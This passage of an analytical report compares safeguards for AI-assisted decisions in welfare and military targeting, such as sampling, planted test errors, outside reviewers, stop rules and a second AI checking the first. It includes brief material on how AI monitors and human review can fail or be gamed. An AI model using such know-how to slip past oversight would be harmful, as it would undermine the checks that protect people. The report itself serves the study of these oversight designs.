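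The best evidence for caps is indirect. Patent examiners do better work when they have more hours per application, so a cap that preserves those hours should improve their decisions.

### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling means checking a random sample of a batch and accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the result. Manufacturers use it for goods that are too numerous to inspect one by one.

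Suppose reviewers check 100 proposals and accept the batch if they find at most two errors. If a share *p* of the proposals is wrong, the chance of accepting a large batch is

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 + 4,950p²(1 − p)^98.

The three terms are the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Chance that the batch passes | Wrong proposals in a batch of 2,000 |
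|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 20 |
| 2% | 68% | 40 |
| 5% | 12% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 200 |

At half an hour per check, the 12 reviewers can finish the sample in a day, whereas the whole batch would take them 14.

The sample is useful only if the checks are thorough. A four-minute check that finds 35% of errors makes a batch with 10% errors look like one with 3.5%, which raises its chance of passing from 0.2% to 32%. A manager could also keep drawing new samples until one passes. A batch with 5% errors has a 47% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Someone outside the unit should therefore draw the sample, and only once.

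This method would have quickly exposed some of the worst systems. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that its computer had made alone, 93% were wrong. A reviewer checking a sample would probably have found the third error, enough to reject the batch, within the first four files. Israeli staff reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's names, and the army accepted the list with 10% errors. The army would almost certainly have rejected it under the two-error rule.

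A low error rate may still be too high when each error can kill someone. If 1% of a list of 37,000 names is wrong, that is 370 people, and the list would usually still pass a sample check. A larger sample allows a stricter limit, but sampling soon stops saving much work. To be reasonably sure that fewer than four names were wrong, staff would have to check more than half the list and find no errors.

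A target list's overall error rate gives no reason to attack any particular person on it. The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify their targets. A military can therefore reject a list because a sample contains too many errors, but a sample with few errors can't replace checking each name.

### Planted test items

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. A benefits agency could test the staff who check debts in the same way, by mixing in some it knows to be false.

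A manager can estimate how many real errors reviewers miss by planting known errors among the proposals. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and reject 30 proposals that really were wrong, they probably caught about 60% of the real errors. That would mean there were about 50 real errors and 20 got through. The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones.

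Planting errors can show whether reviewers who approve nearly everything would catch a dangerous action. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a planted dangerous command. Anthropic did not test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers better, but Wolfe's volunteers missed a smaller share of objects when objects were more common, which suggests that it might. An organisation with ten errors in a queue of 1,000 would have to plant 100 more to raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%. If its reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss an average of 1.6 of the ten real errors instead of three. The extra checks would take 50 hours, which is worthwhile if they prevent a strike on the wrong house but not if they prevent a mistaken expense payment.

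Staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so reviewers who catch every planted arithmetic mistake may still miss a wrong address. In military targeting, a planted item could also lead to a real attack, so the military would have to run the test on a copy of the queue or have a separate system that blocks the false target before anyone can fire at it.

### Reviewers outside the production chain

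People whose job is to produce targets may not look hard for reasons to drop them. In August 2022, a year after the missile strike on civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which gave other staff the job of looking for those reasons. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

According to ProPublica, the programme's staff were meant to map where civilians lived and moved before an operation, and update the no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. After reports of civilian deaths, they were meant to find out what had gone wrong and include the lessons in training. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the programme had just under 200 people and cost around $80 million a year. Some of the staff acted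 as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon handled training, data and research.

The programme was behind schedule before it was cut. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The Inspector General found that 15 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and that the steering committee had not decided until December 2024 who was responsible for the actions.

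Early in 2025, the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the top commanders three options for shrinking or ending the programme. Nine chose the mildest, which would cut 65% of the staff but keep the programme working, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

Hegseth cut the programme much further. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report that the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command kept one person from a team of ten, according to The Intercept, or 16, according to Defense One. ProPublica reports, however, that it refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026,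 Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran.

Nobody knows how many lives the programme saved, partly because the Pentagon chose not to measure its effect. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024) recommended performance goals and measures after officials in one part of the department said they did not know what the plan was supposed to achieve, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation.

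Deaths rose after the cuts. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But the administration also launched far more strikes, allowed more types of target and let lower-ranking officers authorise force, so the staffing cuts may explain only a small part of the rise.

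The strike on the school in Minab is also ambiguous evidence. Former staff told ProPublica that under the old system they would have started checking the no-strike list for Iran months before the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investigators named staffing cuts among the causes. But the school's entry was already wrong in 2023 and 2024, when the programme was growing, and nobody corrected it then. The staff may not have looked closely at Iran before anyone was planning a campaign there.

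Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. The commanders' replies are evidence against a chilling effect, since they would have suffered most from any delay and nearly all wanted to keep the staff. They may simply have been reluctant to lose staff, but Central Command also wrote that the programme made its forces more precise.

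The reviewers were separate from the staff who produced targets, but they still worked for the defence secretary, who could remove them. A defence official told The Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen. Congress had passed a law requiring the Pentagon to run the centre and follow a policy on civilian harm, so Hegseth could not formally close the centre, but he could still remove its staff. In a letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026) and other lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had refused to produce a plan for complying with that law.

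The programme may partly return. In April 2026, a senior Pentagon official proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the army to the Joint Staff, which works across all the services. But in September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of an international civilian protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

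### Stop rules

A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts action until a review is finished. Software teams use a version called an error budget. If a service fails more often than the agreed limit allows, they release nothing new until they have found and fixed the cause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a stop rule for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system's use in comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role.

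It helps to set the rule for halting a system beforehand, because the people who would have to halt it are often defending it. Australian ministers defended Robodebt, and its income averaging went on for more than two years. A rule that suspended averaging if more than 5% of a random sample of debts proved wrong might have ended it within weeks.

Even a slow stop rule could have helped in Iran. The early damage assessment that implicated the United States in Minab took a week. If the pace of strikes was steady after the first day, about 10,000 of the 13,000 targets had still not been struck by then. Commanders could have continued the war but suspended attacks on fixed sites with old files until somebody had looked at a recent image of each site.

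The trigger is hard to choose. If one target in 1,000 were wrong, a military striking 340 a day would make a mistake about every three days, so a rule triggered by every mistake would rarely let the system run. But a rule triggered only by mistakes the military had confirmed might never apply. In May, Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Wes Bryant, a former senior adviser to the civilian-harm programme, told ProPublica that every command's first response is to deny that it killed civilians. It would be better than either rule to have an outside panel judge within a few days whether the evidence was credible, and to apply the rule if it was.

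An enemy could try to exploit the rule by inventing casualties or by moving civilians next to military sites. A panel could reject invented reports, but it could not remove the incentive to endanger civilians. Limiting the pause to one kind of target would reduce what the enemy gains.

### A second AI that checks the first

Since Minab, Central Command has added more checks to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

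Whether this would prevent another Minab depends on what the checker can read. Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong, 60 of them because an official database is out of date, and the checker catches 80% of the errors for which it has evidence. If it relies on the same database, it catches 32 of the other 40, and 68 errors remain. Even a perfect model would miss the 60 errors caused by the database. If the checker also has recent images and public websites that show what the sites are now, it catches 80 errors, and 20 remain.

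The added public information is probably more valuable than the extra analysis. The school in Minab, for example, had a website with photographs of its pupils. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so if an analyst dismisses a warning, the wrong entry remains for the next reviewer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps between the military's systems. However, an ordinary link between the two databases could have passed on the analyst's 2019 note about the school without AI.

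Models can share errors even when they have good data, since different language models often give the same wrong answer. A checker also creates work for reviewers. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 13,000 targets, they would have 650 extra files to examine.

An AI checker can still be much better than a tired person. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that people let through. No comparable figure has been published for Maven, and it is easier to recognise a dangerous command from its text than a school from an old military file.

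The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has built an AI assistant that helps assess the civilian surroundings of an operation. The Intercept reports that it cut the time this took by 97% in an army exercise, which would reduce a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. A defence official credited a related tool, built with Maven's help, with a "better layer of protection" for civilians. But the 97% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the army could use the saved time to approve more strikes.

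### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that decide who gets public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this for every decision. They recommend building deliberate pauses into the software, providing training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating reviewers before their attention fades.

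An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover targeting software such as Lavender.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive governs weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets and plans for people to approve. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning and the choice of targets, but would not require a pause after serious harm.

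The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that militaries review operations afterwards, and retest or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. It has also warned that faster decisions can leave people too little time for the judgements that the law of war requires. Its advice does not bind governments, but the law of war does, and it already obliges forces to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

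A general duty of oversight is easy to satisfy on paper. For example, Cigna's doctors signed each denial. A law would be easier to enforce if it required organisations to publish how many hours their reviewers worked, how many decisions they made and what share of planted errors they caught. With the first two figures, an inspector could have calculated, without opening any patient's file, that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Armed forces would resist publishing such numbers, but could give them to a legislature in confidence.

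### Strength of evidence and wartime urgency

The table ranks the designs by how good the evidence is that they reduce wrong actions or reliably detect them.

| Design | Best evidence | Likely weakness in war |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance sampling | Probability theory, if the checks are thorough | Leaders accept a higher error rate |
| Caps and lapse rules | Patent examiners decide better with more time | Leaders lift the cap |
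| Planted errors | A large test of people approving commands | Commanders suspend the tests to save time |
| AI checkers | The same test, but no published results for targeting | Commanders use the speed to strike more targets |
| Outside reviewers | Commanders' opinions, with no measure of effect | Too few trained staff when war begins |
| Stop rules | An analogy with software, with no trial in targeting | Leaders deny that the trigger has been met |
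| General duties of oversight | Little evidence that they make checks effective | Enforcement comes after the strikes, if at all |

Caps rank above planted errors and AI checkers because the patent evidence comes from professionals making real decisions, although it concerns review time rather than caps. Planted errors rank above AI checkers because they directly measure review quality in any field, whereas an AI checker that works on code may fail on targets.

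Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Caps and stop rules are the most likely to fail in these conditions, because they slow an operation that leaders want to speed up. Netanyahu reportedly did not accept a lack of approved targets as a reason to bomb less, and a cap on reviewers' hours would hardly have stopped him. Outside review can also fail before a war starts, as it did in the United States, because a military that has let its outside reviewers go can't recruit and train replacements in a few weeks.

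Sampling and AI checks are fast enough to continue during a war, but leaders can ignore the results more easily then than in peacetime, when nobody is waiting to strike. Checking 300 entries from a list of fixed targets would take about 150 hours. If 30 of them were out of date, a plan to strike 1,000 such targets on the first day of a war would probably include about 100 outdated entries. Commanders would know this before the war, while they still had time to check all 1,000.
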